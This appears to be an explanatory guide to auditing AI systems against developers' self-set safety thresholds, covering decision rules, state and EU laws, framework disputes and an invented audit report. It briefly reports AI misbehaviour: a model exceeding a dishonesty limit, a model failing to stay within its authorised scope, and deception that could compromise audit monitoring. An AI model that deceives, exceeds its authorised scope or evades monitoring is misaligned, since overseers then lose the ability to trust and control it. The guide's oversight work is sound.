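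Alternatively, the auditor can require a second miss on fresh items before recording a breach. If a compliant system has a 5 per cent chance of missing each time, its chance of missing twice in a row is also 0.25 per cent. However, a system that really is in breach then has two chances to pass.

The pass mark needs no such correction. A system that breaks even one of its 20 limits can pass the audit only through a false pass on that metric, and the chance of that is still at most 5 per cent. But adding metrics makes it harder for a compliant system to prove compliance on all of them. If it has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent metrics, it passes them all only 12 per cent of the time, so audits with many metrics need larger samples for each.

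### A complete rule

When a customer requests a statement of conformity, the international standard for testing laboratories requires the laboratory and the customer to agree on the decision rule, unless the specification already contains one. NIST recommends a similar order for AI tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide, issued in January 2026, that begins with an evaluation's objectives and ends with analysis and reporting.

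The invented developer promised to compare only the score with the limit, so its auditor has to do the same. If the developer wanted to promise more for its next version, and added a limit on refusing legitimate requests, it and the auditor could agree on the following rule before testing.

| Element | What the rule specifies |
|---|---|
| Claims | The consumer app answers at most 5% of prohibited requests and refuses at most 5% of legitimate requests on the same subjects |
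| Sample | 1,000 requests of each kind, which the auditor draws at random from a larger pool with no reworded duplicates |
| Replies | One per request, at the app's normal settings |
| Grading | People check every disputed verdict before anyone calculates the totals |
| Pass on a metric | 38 errors or fewer (exact one-sided upper bound, 95% confidence) |
| Fail on a metric | 65 errors or more (exact one-sided lower bound, 97.5% confidence, because there are two metrics) |
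| Not shown | 39 to 64 errors |
| Overall result | Pass if both metrics pass; fail if either fails; otherwise not shown |
| Stopping | The auditor completes all 2,000 requests, whatever the early results |
| Retests | None for the same version; a changed version gets fresh requests |
| Technical faults | The auditor repeats only the requests that an outage affected, before anyone sees the grades |

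The developer can calculate its chance of passing before it agrees. If the true rate is 3 per cent on both metrics and the results are independent, the app will pass about 88 per cent of the time. At 4 per cent on both, it will pass about 17 per cent of the time. In that case, the developer would do better to improve the app or pay for a larger sample.

Catapang's protocol puts the thresholds in a time-stamped file before the analysis and requires a documented reason for any later change. The same record here would let a reader check whether somebody had raised the pass mark from 38 to 40 after seeing a count of 39.

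## When a missed threshold counts as non-compliance

Suppose the invented developer releases the next version of its chat assistant on 1 March, and in May the auditor finds that it answers 70 of 1,000 prohibited requests. Under the rule they agreed on, 65 or more errors is a fail, so the assistant has missed its threshold. That doesn't yet establish that the developer broke its own policy, let alone the law.

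### Four events that people call a breach

A system misses a threshold when its score falls on the wrong side under the decision rule. The miss breaches a policy only if the developer had committed to meeting that threshold for that system on that date, with no exemption. The breach is a legal violation only if a statute or contract made the commitment binding. A sanction, such as a fine, follows only if someone with the power to impose it decides to.

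A developer can miss a threshold without breaking its own policy, and break its policy without breaking the law. If the May test was on a trial version for 50 volunteers, and the policy covers only public releases, the developer missed its threshold but didn't break its policy. If it did break its policy but is too small for any law on safety frameworks to apply, it broke no such law. xAI's coding model exceeded the company's limit on lying in August 2025, four months before California's law on frameworks took effect. A developer can also break the law without missing a threshold, for instance by never publishing a framework.

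An auditor can establish that a developer missed a threshold and, if the policy is clear, that the miss breached the policy. Only a court can settle whether the developer broke the law, so an auditor who writes "illegal" in a finding claims more than the evidence supports.

### What the policy has to settle beforehand

Most arguments about policy breaches are about matters the developer could have settled in a sentence before the test. The hypothetical developer might publish these terms.

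| What to settle | Entry for the invented assistant |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Every version of the consumer app that anyone outside the company can use |
| Exemptions | None, unless the board approves one before release and publishes the reason |
| Date of measurement | Within 30 days before release, on the version going out, and every six months after that |
| Changes that require a new test | A new model, a new filter, or a gain of 5 points on a named capability benchmark |
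| Time to remedy | 14 days to fix or withdraw the app; the breach stays on the record |
| Ambiguous wording | A named outside arbiter decides; until then the stricter reading applies |
| Revision | A looser limit applies only to versions released at least 90 days after its publication |

An auditor should record a breach with its dates even if the developer repairs the fault quickly and wants the breach cancelled. If the hypothetical developer mends its filter on 12 May and the app then passes, the app will already have spent 72 days answering 7 per cent of prohibited requests. At 10,000 such requests a year, that is about 138 answers, some 40 more than at a 5 per cent rate. The repair does not undo those answers, though a fast remedy is a good reason for a smaller sanction.

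### Three disputes about wording

In early 2026, three of the largest developers faced accusations of evading or weakening their own frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes all three cases, drawing on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. It is a critic's account and contains at least one error, giving Grok 4.1's 49 per cent dishonesty rate as an honesty rate. But it includes replies from the companies, and much of the disagreement is about what their policies mean.

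#### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classed as High in cybersecurity. Critics say this classification meant that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

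OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the duty to apply only when a model is High in cybersecurity and can also act on its own over long periods. This distinction makes some sense, since a model that hacks well but needs constant direction is easier to supervise. OpenAI also disclosed the problem itself. But two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

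OpenAI's reading would also make the duty depend on a finding that the company cannot reliably make, since it says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Successive models could reach High without the duty ever taking effect. A policy with such a condition needs a default for when nobody can test it, and the safer default is to treat the condition as met.

Gallagher points out that no independent body could decide between the two readings before the model went on sale. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule would help here. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it at any time before February. Without such a rule, an auditor could only report both readings and record that the safeguards may have fallen short under the stricter one.

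#### Google and Deep Think

On 12 February, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

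When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. In a second reply, Google said further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that for seven days people were using a frontier model while the published evaluation covered its predecessor.

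That inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The score comparison is also weaker than it looks because it compares a special reasoning mode with an ordinary model. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. Even so, it's hard to argue that a near tripling of the score is not a material increase. Google's two replies are also somewhat at odds, because if it believed the old evaluations still applied, it had less need for new ones.

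The wording Gallagher quotes required Google to evaluate the update, and Google says it did. Gallagher quotes no promise to publish the results. The right finding is "not shown", because outsiders can't tell whether the evaluations took place before the launch or what they covered. Google could have avoided the argument by naming the benchmark and the size of gain that would trigger a new test.

#### Anthropic's two documents

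The Anthropic dispute involves no missed threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had promised that if a model reached a given capability, the company would add a given safeguard or pause. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the RSP without the promise to pause.

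Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the revision to TIME, saying the company couldn't make one-sided commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". His colleague Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also defended the revision. He argued that if crossing a threshold means a ruinous slowdown, the people who measure the model come under enormous pressure to find that it hasn't crossed. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Gallagher objects that the arrangement combines detailed commitments that nobody can enforce with vague ones that are enforceable.

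Revising a policy openly is not a breach of it, so an auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with the documents in force on each date might well find full compliance. But the split makes it uncertain which document California can enforce. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the RSP seems to fit too. A prosecutor could at least argue that both documents count. California also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, so a false claim to be following the RSP could be a violation even if breaking the RSP is not.

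#### A decision that outsiders could not check

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI acted on a safety result at considerable cost to itself, though no law or auditor required it to. But without a published test or limit, nobody outside OpenAI could establish how far the model fell short, or whether earlier models would have failed the same standard.

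### What the laws make binding

For an auditor, the most important provision in the laws of California and New York and the relevant parts of the EU AI Act is the developer's duty to comply with its own framework. Cooley (2026), a law firm's briefing, leaves this duty out when it describes these laws as generally requiring developers to assess and disclose their risks, though that description fits most of the provisions.

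#### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, but the act sets no required level for any safety metric. Its numerical thresholds determine only which companies, models and harms it covers.

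A limit becomes binding when the developer puts it in the framework. Failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. If the invented developer had put its 5 per cent limit in such a framework, and was large enough, it could face a penalty for releasing an app that failed. This clause would not apply if it had made the promise only in an advertisement.

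The act's good-faith exception covers only statements. A developer that reasonably but mistakenly reports a pass is protected from a penalty for the report, but not for the breach itself. The act gives developers no period in which to correct a breach. It also does not define how many violations one bad release involves, which could greatly affect the total penalty because the maximum is set "per violation".

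It matters because the maximum penalty is small. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was in progress, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Gallagher reported that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, a rate at which the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

SB 53 also lets developers revise their frameworks without anyone's approval. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act sets no standard for the quality of the justification, but an auditor can check that one exists. xAI's framework of June 2026 dropped its only two numerical limits without explanation, so an auditor should look for a justification published elsewhere. If there is none, and removing the limits counts as a material change, xAI did not meet the requirement.

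The act also bears on the Deep Think dispute. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or at the launch of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. But the developer's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantially modified, so the dispute still depends on Google's wording.

#### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026, California enacted two more laws, which regulate auditors but do not regulate developers' scores. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe the benchmarks and metrics they propose to use, so auditors make the initial choice of tests. The law does not require developers to undergo an audit, and failing to meet a standard cannot by itself create liability.

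If someone sues over harm from an AI system, however, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. Read literally, the clause gives weight to having had an audit, whatever its result, although a court would presumably want to know whether the system passed. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group that opposed the bill, objected that nobody had defined which standards were "identified" and feared that companies would buy audits defensively.

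An earlier version of California's SB 813 covered assessments under an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis. Amendments on 24 August removed the state's task of developing both that standard and a minimum standard for compliance. Those standards could have set the external minimum that SB 53 lacks. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the deletion, arguing that auditing methods are still too immature for a state to favour some of them. That argument is reasonable, but without the state standards, the only limits available are those developers set themselves.

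The companion law requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed an executive order to speed this up. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 1 May 2027 as the new deadline for the credential's criteria, but gives two dates for the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for expert recommendations on independent verification of developers' frameworks, auditors inside the laboratories and a government-verified "kill switch".

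#### Illinois, New York and the European Union

Unlike California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits, starting on 1 January 2028. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes the Illinois law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on frameworks, so an auditor would have to check whether a developer stayed within any numerical limit in its framework. As in California, the law sets no limit if the framework has none.

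The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied", which is a less definite verdict than a pass or fail. If the verdict is negative, the auditor must explain each deviation, according to another briefing on Mondaq. If a developer kept 39 of its framework's 40 commitments but missed an answer-rate limit by one point, one auditor could call that substantial compliance and another could refuse to, particularly if the missed limit concerned nerve agents. The audit needs a rule on whether one missed threshold is enough to deny substantial compliance.

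The state may also find it hard to detect a missed threshold. DLA Piper notes that developers may redact the audit report to protect trade secrets or public safety before sending it to the Attorney General, and that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. A developer could plausibly argue that disclosing a precise failure rate on questions about pathogens would endanger the public. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

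New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same two maximum penalties. It requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but it doesn't require an audit. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it, according to Gallagher. The EU AI Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for robustness.

| Law or agreement | Sets a numeric level for a safety metric | What it does with the developer's own limit |
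|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | Enforces it, if it is in the framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Nothing directly; they regulate auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Enforces it, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Enforces it, from 2027 |
| EU code of practice | No | Holds signatories to their frameworks |
| White House accord | No | Nothing legally; companies promise internal controls and outside evaluation |

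#### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the bill was still before Congress in mid-September 2026, when OpenAI announced its support for parts of it. DLA Piper describes another federal proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license the auditors. Federal action could also remove the state duties. In March the White House called for Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it. Still, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

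President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September. It has four layers: controls on each model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The National Law Review notes that the accord has no penalties, no standards for what auditors must test and no duty to publish their reports. A company could therefore miss a threshold, hear about it from its auditor and tell nobody outside the boardroom, and still comply with the accord. For now, the accord is useful as a possible draft of a law, and the signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to codify the steps.

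### A law that requires a score and no result

An employer violates New York City's Local Law 144 if it uses a hiring tool that has not had a bias audit in the past year. The law doesn't require any particular audit result, so an impact ratio of 0.4 does not put the employer in violation of it, though it might under other laws.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reviewed audits conducted under the law. They work for a company that sells such audits, so they know the practice well but have an interest in stricter rules. They report that if an auditor finds a tool outside the customary 80 per cent range, "no action would be taken". The law also does not specify where the data must come from or how recent they must be. They suspect, based on the population figures in some published audits, that the data did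 not come from New York.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs, 150 of them from one small group, and the tool selects 3 of those 150 while selecting 20 per cent of the group it favours most. The small group's impact ratio is 0.1, but the auditor doesn't have to calculate it because the group is only 1.5 per cent of applicants. At the favoured group's rate, the tool would have selected about 30 of the 150, and chance does not explain a shortfall that large. Auditors justify the exclusion by saying that small groups give unreliable statistics, but a minimum number of people would be a better rule than a percentage, because 2 per cent of a million applicants is 20,000, so auditors could leave out a group of almost that size.

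New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes the metric but sets no passing score. The AI safety laws in California and Illinois enforce the thresholds developers set for themselves, but don't require developers to set numerical ones for their safeguards. A missed threshold is a legal violation only if the metric and the required level both exist and the law makes that level binding.

### Fixed lines, judgement and vague promises

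A fixed line lets a developer work out before release whether it will pass, and lets outsiders check the result. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the number while the technology is changing. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has said that SB 53 is arguably stronger for prescribing so little, because policymakers can't yet define the best standards and technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules but thinks the companies are no better placed to do it. Gallagher suggests following American accounting, where an expert non-profit board writes the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator, though no such body exists for AI.

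Judgement can allow for a flawed benchmark, but outsiders find a judgement much harder to contest than a number. The two approaches can work together if the fixed line decides whether there is a breach and judgement is used only to grant exemptions, which a named person must sign before release, with reasons that the public can read. If OpenAI had published its narrower reading of the safeguard duty this way in January, critics could have attacked the policy, but they would have had much less ground for calling the release a breach.

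Karnofsky's point about pressure complicates the case for fixed lines, because the worse the consequences of being on the wrong side of a line, the stronger the temptation to measure generously. This is a reason to have outsiders do the measuring and to start with sanctions a company can bear, such as a short delay and a public notice. It is a weaker reason to abolish the line, since a company under commercial pressure can distort its overall judgement at least as easily as a test score.

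The present laws also give developers a reason to be vague. Suppose two developers have equally good systems and each makes four releases a year. One has a 5 per cent limit in its framework and a 10 per cent chance of breaching it at each release. If the releases are independent, its chance of at least one breach in the year is 34 per cent. The other promises only "appropriate safeguards", and its chance of a provable breach is close to zero. A careful lawyer would advise the first developer to use similarly vague wording, because even if the fine is trivial, a public finding that a company broke its own safety policy is a serious matter.

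Customers who insist on numbers create some pressure the other way, and regulators could add more. In the Carnegie Endowment's report, Ziosi and the other contributors list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53. The state could require every framework to include at least one numerical limit on a safeguard, with a full specification of the test, and still let the developer choose the figure. A developer could still choose a lax figure, but it could no longer make itself legally safer than a stricter developer by giving no number, and outsiders would have a figure to criticise.

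## What a report on one system should say

Readers can check an audit against a published limit only if they know exactly what the auditor tested. A report therefore works best when it covers one version of one system over a stated period. A developer that sells one model in three forms, each with its own filters and tools, has three systems.

### One model, three findings

Suppose the invented developer extends its 5 per cent limit to everything it sells. The same model is now available in the consumer app, through an API, and as a coding agent that can run programs on a customer's computer.

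| System | What surrounds the model | Result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | A filter on every reply | Answers 31 of 1,000 prohibited requests (3.1%) | Pass |
| API | No filter; customers write the instructions | Answers 90 of 1,000 prohibited requests (9%) | Fail |
| Coding agent | A filter on text but not on actions | Carries out 24 of 200 malicious tasks (12%) | Fail |

A single verdict on "the model" would be wrong about at least one of these systems. The two failures also need different fixes, because the API needs a filter and the agent needs limits on the commands it can run. The agent also needs its own test, because explaining how ransomware works is different from installing it.

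Auditors of large online platforms in the European Union already assess each service separately under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) covers only YouTube, for the period from 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024.

### When a report goes out of date

A report on the consumer app describes the app as it was during the test. If the developer loosens the filter in June because customers complain about refusals, a pass from May is still an accurate record of the earlier version, but it is no longer evidence about the app on sale.

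Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. Their examples of changes that can matter include new tools, a different safety filter, and new rules for which model handles which request. They propose that a finding should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it stop holding, but acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change has to be. Until there is, the auditor should list in the report the changes that would make the finding lapse. The list should include a new model, filter or set of standing instructions, but not a redesigned menu. The report also needs an expiry date, because attackers can find new jailbreaks even if the system hasn't changed.

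Under the DSA, each audit period starts where the last one ended, so there are no gaps between audits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, also requires auditors to document any limited period in which the platform did not comply, even if it complied the rest of the time.

### What the report should contain

California's AB 1405, the law on AI auditors, lists what an audit report must include. It applies to audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The table compares its list, as CalMatters reproduces it, with what a reader would need to check a finding against a threshold.

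| What a reader needs | What AB 1405 requires |
|---|---|
| System and version, with dates | The scope and objectives of the audit |
| Criteria: the limit, its source and the decision rule | No separate item |
| Access the auditor had | Any material gaps in access or evidence |
| Tests run | Documentation that shows the basis of the results |
| Score with its uncertainty | The results, with no mention of uncertainty |
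| Finding on each threshold | Whether the company followed its internal safety standards, where these are in scope |
| Exceptions the developer invoked, and departures from the test plan | No separate item |
| Remedies | Measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, if appropriate |
| What the auditor did not examine | Limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess |

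The law's strongest reporting requirements are about disclosing limitations. An auditor who planned to test the app in six languages but tested it only in English must disclose that. But the law does not expressly require a list of what was outside the audit's scope, so a report on the consumer app could comply without mentioning that an unfiltered API exists.

AB 1405 is weakest on the limit, the score and the rule for comparing them, which decide a close case. An auditor could report that an app "met its standard for refusals" without giving any of the three, although the supporting documents would have to contain them. The auditor must give the report to the audited company and keep it for ten years, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

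### Forms of verdict

Financial auditors issue one of four standard opinions. An unqualified opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means they are fair except for a specific matter, which the auditor either found to be wrong or could not check. An adverse opinion means errors are so widespread that the accounts as a whole are misleading. An auditor who can't get enough evidence to form an opinion issues a disclaimer.

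DSA auditors choose one of three conclusions for each obligation. "Positive" means the platform complied, and "negative" means it did not. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the platform supplied. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, the report must explain why.

The next table applies both sets of verdicts to an AI system with ten published limits.

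| Result for the AI system | Financial audit | DSA audit |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all ten | Unqualified | Positive |
| Meets all ten, but the auditor considers one limit too lax | Unqualified | Positive with comments |
| Meets nine and misses one | Qualified | Negative |
| Misses most of them | Adverse | Negative |
| The developer withheld the access needed to test most of them | Disclaimer | No conclusion, with reasons |

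The comparison with financial audit is imperfect because a financial opinion is about whether a company's statements are accurate. A company close to bankruptcy can receive an unqualified opinion if its accounts describe its situation fairly. Similarly, an auditor can confirm a developer's published answer rate of 9 per cent and still record a breach of a 5 per cent limit. The report should therefore state separately whether the published score is accurate and whether the system met the limit.

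Financial auditors also choose between a qualified and an adverse opinion partly by how widespread the errors are. This is a poor way to judge how dangerous an AI system is, because a failure confined to its limit on nerve agents may be the worst it could have.

"Positive with comments" is useful in AI audits because it lets the auditor record that a developer kept its promise and add that the promised limit was too lax.

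A disclaimer needs more care because a developer that expects to fail could withhold access to get "not shown" instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. At the least, the report should state whether a result is "not shown" because the sample was too small or because the developer refused access.

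### What the published DSA audits found

Under the DSA, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that all 19 audit reports in the first round in 2024, except Wikipedia's, included negative conclusions. An early comparison by the accounting firm KPMG (2025) indicates that some auditors also disclaimed an opinion.

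The second round covered 23 services. KPMG counted 19 negative opinions, one positive (Stripchat) and one positive with comments (Snapchat). Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. Yet only 6 per cent of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11 per cent the year before.

The overall opinion therefore carries little information. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each has a more than 95 per cent chance of failing at least one. A platform that misses one deadline gets the same overall result as one that ignores half the law, and halving the number of failures barely changes that result.

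At least one auditor worked around this. The legend in its audit report on a Google service (Google, 2025) separates "negative – except for", meaning partial compliance, from "not in compliance", and puts partial failures that the company has since remedied in another group. This resembles the difference between qualified and adverse opinions, although the EU rules contain no such categories.

An AI audit should keep the strict rule, since a system that breaks one safety limit has not met all of them. But the auditor must report the finding on each threshold beside the overall verdict, with the size of any miss. The DSA results also suggest that specific requirements lead to clear findings of failure. Platforms most often failed Article 16.5, which concerns prompt notices that explain how to contest a decision. KPMG (2025) counted negative conclusions on it in 43 per cent of reports.

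Read literally, the EU rules could allow an overall opinion of "positive with comments" even when the auditor reached no conclusion on one obligation, as long as another conclusion was positive with comments and none was negative. The auditor is supposed to have reasonable assurance about the whole opinion, which should prevent this, but an AI version of the rules would be safer if it forbade an overall pass while any threshold is "not shown".

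### How much the auditor took on trust

The 95 per cent confidence in an audit result accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If the developer recognised the auditor's account and gave it a stricter filter than its customers get, the count of 31 answers in 1,000 would be accurate only for that account. Testing 10,000 requests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still not measure the system that customers use.

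Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far an auditor has ruled out such problems. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
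| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to model internals, records and staff | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, data and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

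"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, as of January 2026.

Readers can easily overestimate what a finding shows if the report doesn't state its assurance level. At AAL-1, "the app met its limit" means that it did so if the developer described and supplied it honestly. At AAL-2, the auditor also checks that the tested model is the one customers use. Financial auditors face the same problem, which they call the expectations gap, because the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud.

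Higher levels on the scale require more proof and also cover more of the company, two things that an audit of a single metric may want to separate. A very thorough audit of one chat app therefore has no obvious place on the scale. Its auditor could state AAL-1 and then list the extra checks. One easy check is to repeat some of the requests from ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify, provided the developer has promised in advance not to punish good-faith testing.

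### Findings on systems and findings on companies

Brundage and colleagues argue that the company as a whole is the most important thing to audit, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. The audited system may behave better than the developer's other systems. Employees may use a more capable model internally with fewer restrictions. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters that the auditor tested, and at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe whole, for instance when an agent chains together individually harmless-looking steps. Auditors have to examine security, the use of computing hardware, and how the company decides what to release, because they can detect little of this by sending requests to a chat app.

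A compliance review of the whole safety framework is one way to cover this. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests turning the framework into a list of controls and checking each one, and describes three increasingly ambitious versions. In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms works from public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. The middle version adds a specialist evaluation firm, internal reports and staff interviews, and the company publishes the overall result. The comprehensive version brings in domain experts and technical evidence, with a public summary report.

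Outsiders would learn little from the minimalist version, since a company that failed its review could make the same announcement. Under the two more ambitious versions, the company also delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

A company report should still list the findings for each system separately, then add the findings on security, internal use and decision-making. Suppose the invented developer's app receives 80 per cent of all prohibited requests, and the API and the coding agent receive 10 per cent each. If they answer 3.1, 9 and 12 per cent of those requests respectively, the company's average is 4.6 per cent. The company would meet a 5 per cent limit on average, although two of its three products would fail it. A bank that is about to buy the coding agent needs to know that the agent's own rate is 12 per cent.

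### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the DSA, the platform selects and pays its auditor, as Google (2025) notes in its published response to an audit. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than others in the industry and made unfavourable findings on obligations that the Commission was investigating. X then hired another firm, BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The article treats the change as a response to the criticism. Companies change auditors for other reasons too, but audit firms that saw this happen could conclude that critical findings may lose them a client.

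AB 1405 bars auditors from checking their own work or having interests that would impair their independence. Nobody may work on an audit if they had a material role in the audited matter at that company during the previous 12 months. The limit on taking a job with the audited company is weaker. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking one for 12 months afterwards. Under the law, reasonable pay from the company is not in itself a conflict.

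Brundage and colleagues agree that payment must not depend on the result, but point out that this isn't enough if the auditor hopes to be hired again. In other fields, a common warning level is when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need ten clients of equal size to keep each at 10 per cent, and only about a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues want urgent research on alternatives to direct payment, with progress towards them by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

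An industry fund that assigned auditors would remove most of their incentive to please a client, though someone would have to keep the industry from controlling the fund. Until such a fund exists, the report should disclose who chose and paid the auditor, what share of the auditor's income the fee represents, and whether the developer recently replaced another auditor.

### Redaction and the right to reply

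Some of the evidence has to stay secret, because published questions about pathogens could help an attacker and a developer could train its next model on published test items. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove.

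The public version should name the system and give the limit, the score, the finding and the assurance level. The developer has already published the limit, so it has little justification for hiding the result. If it persuades an arbitrator that publishing the exact score would be dangerous, the report can still give the finding and note that the score was redacted.

The developer should see a draft and have a fixed time to correct errors. It may know, for example, that an outage caused 20 of the replies graded as refusals. The auditor should check the logs and change the count if the claim is right. If the developer objects to the limit itself, the auditor should print the objection with a response but leave the finding unchanged, because the developer chose that limit. The DSA rules forbid the platform to interfere with the report. They also require the two sides to agree beforehand on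 a procedure for disputes and to attach that agreement to the report. The platform can then respond in a separate document, as Google did.

### An invented report

In this example, the developer has three limits for its consumer app, and the auditor tested each on 1,000 items. The fail line is 66 errors because the decision rule divides the permitted chance of a false fail among the three limits.

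| Limit | Errors | Rate (95% interval) | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at most 5% of prohibited requests | 31 | 3.1% (2.1–4.4%) | **Pass** |
| Answers at most 5% of prohibited requests with a jailbreak added | 84 | 8.4% (6.8–10.3%) | **Fail** |
| Refuses at most 5% of legitimate requests on the same subjects | 47 | 4.7% (3.5–6.2%) | **Not shown** |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overall result | Fail, because the app missed one limit |
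| System | Consumer chat app, version 2.1, on public release since 1 March, with all filters on |
| Criteria | The developer's safety policy, version 4 |
| Decision rule | Pass at 38 errors or fewer, fail at 66 or more, otherwise not shown; both sides agreed to this on 20 April |
| Tests | 3–14 May, in English, one reply per item; people checked all disputed grades |
| Access and assurance | AAL-1. The auditor used an account from the developer and repeated 200 requests from ordinary accounts, with similar results |
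| Exceptions | The developer invoked none. The auditor repeated 12 requests after an outage, before grading |
| Remedies | The policy gives the developer 14 days to fix or withdraw the app. The auditor recommends training the filter on disguised requests, then a new test with new items. At the present refusal rate, proving compliance with the third limit would take about 13,500 requests |
| Not examined | The API, the coding agent, other languages, internal use of the model, and security |
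| Independence | The developer chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee in advance, equal to 8% of the auditor's yearly income. This is the auditor's first audit of the company, which had no previous auditor |
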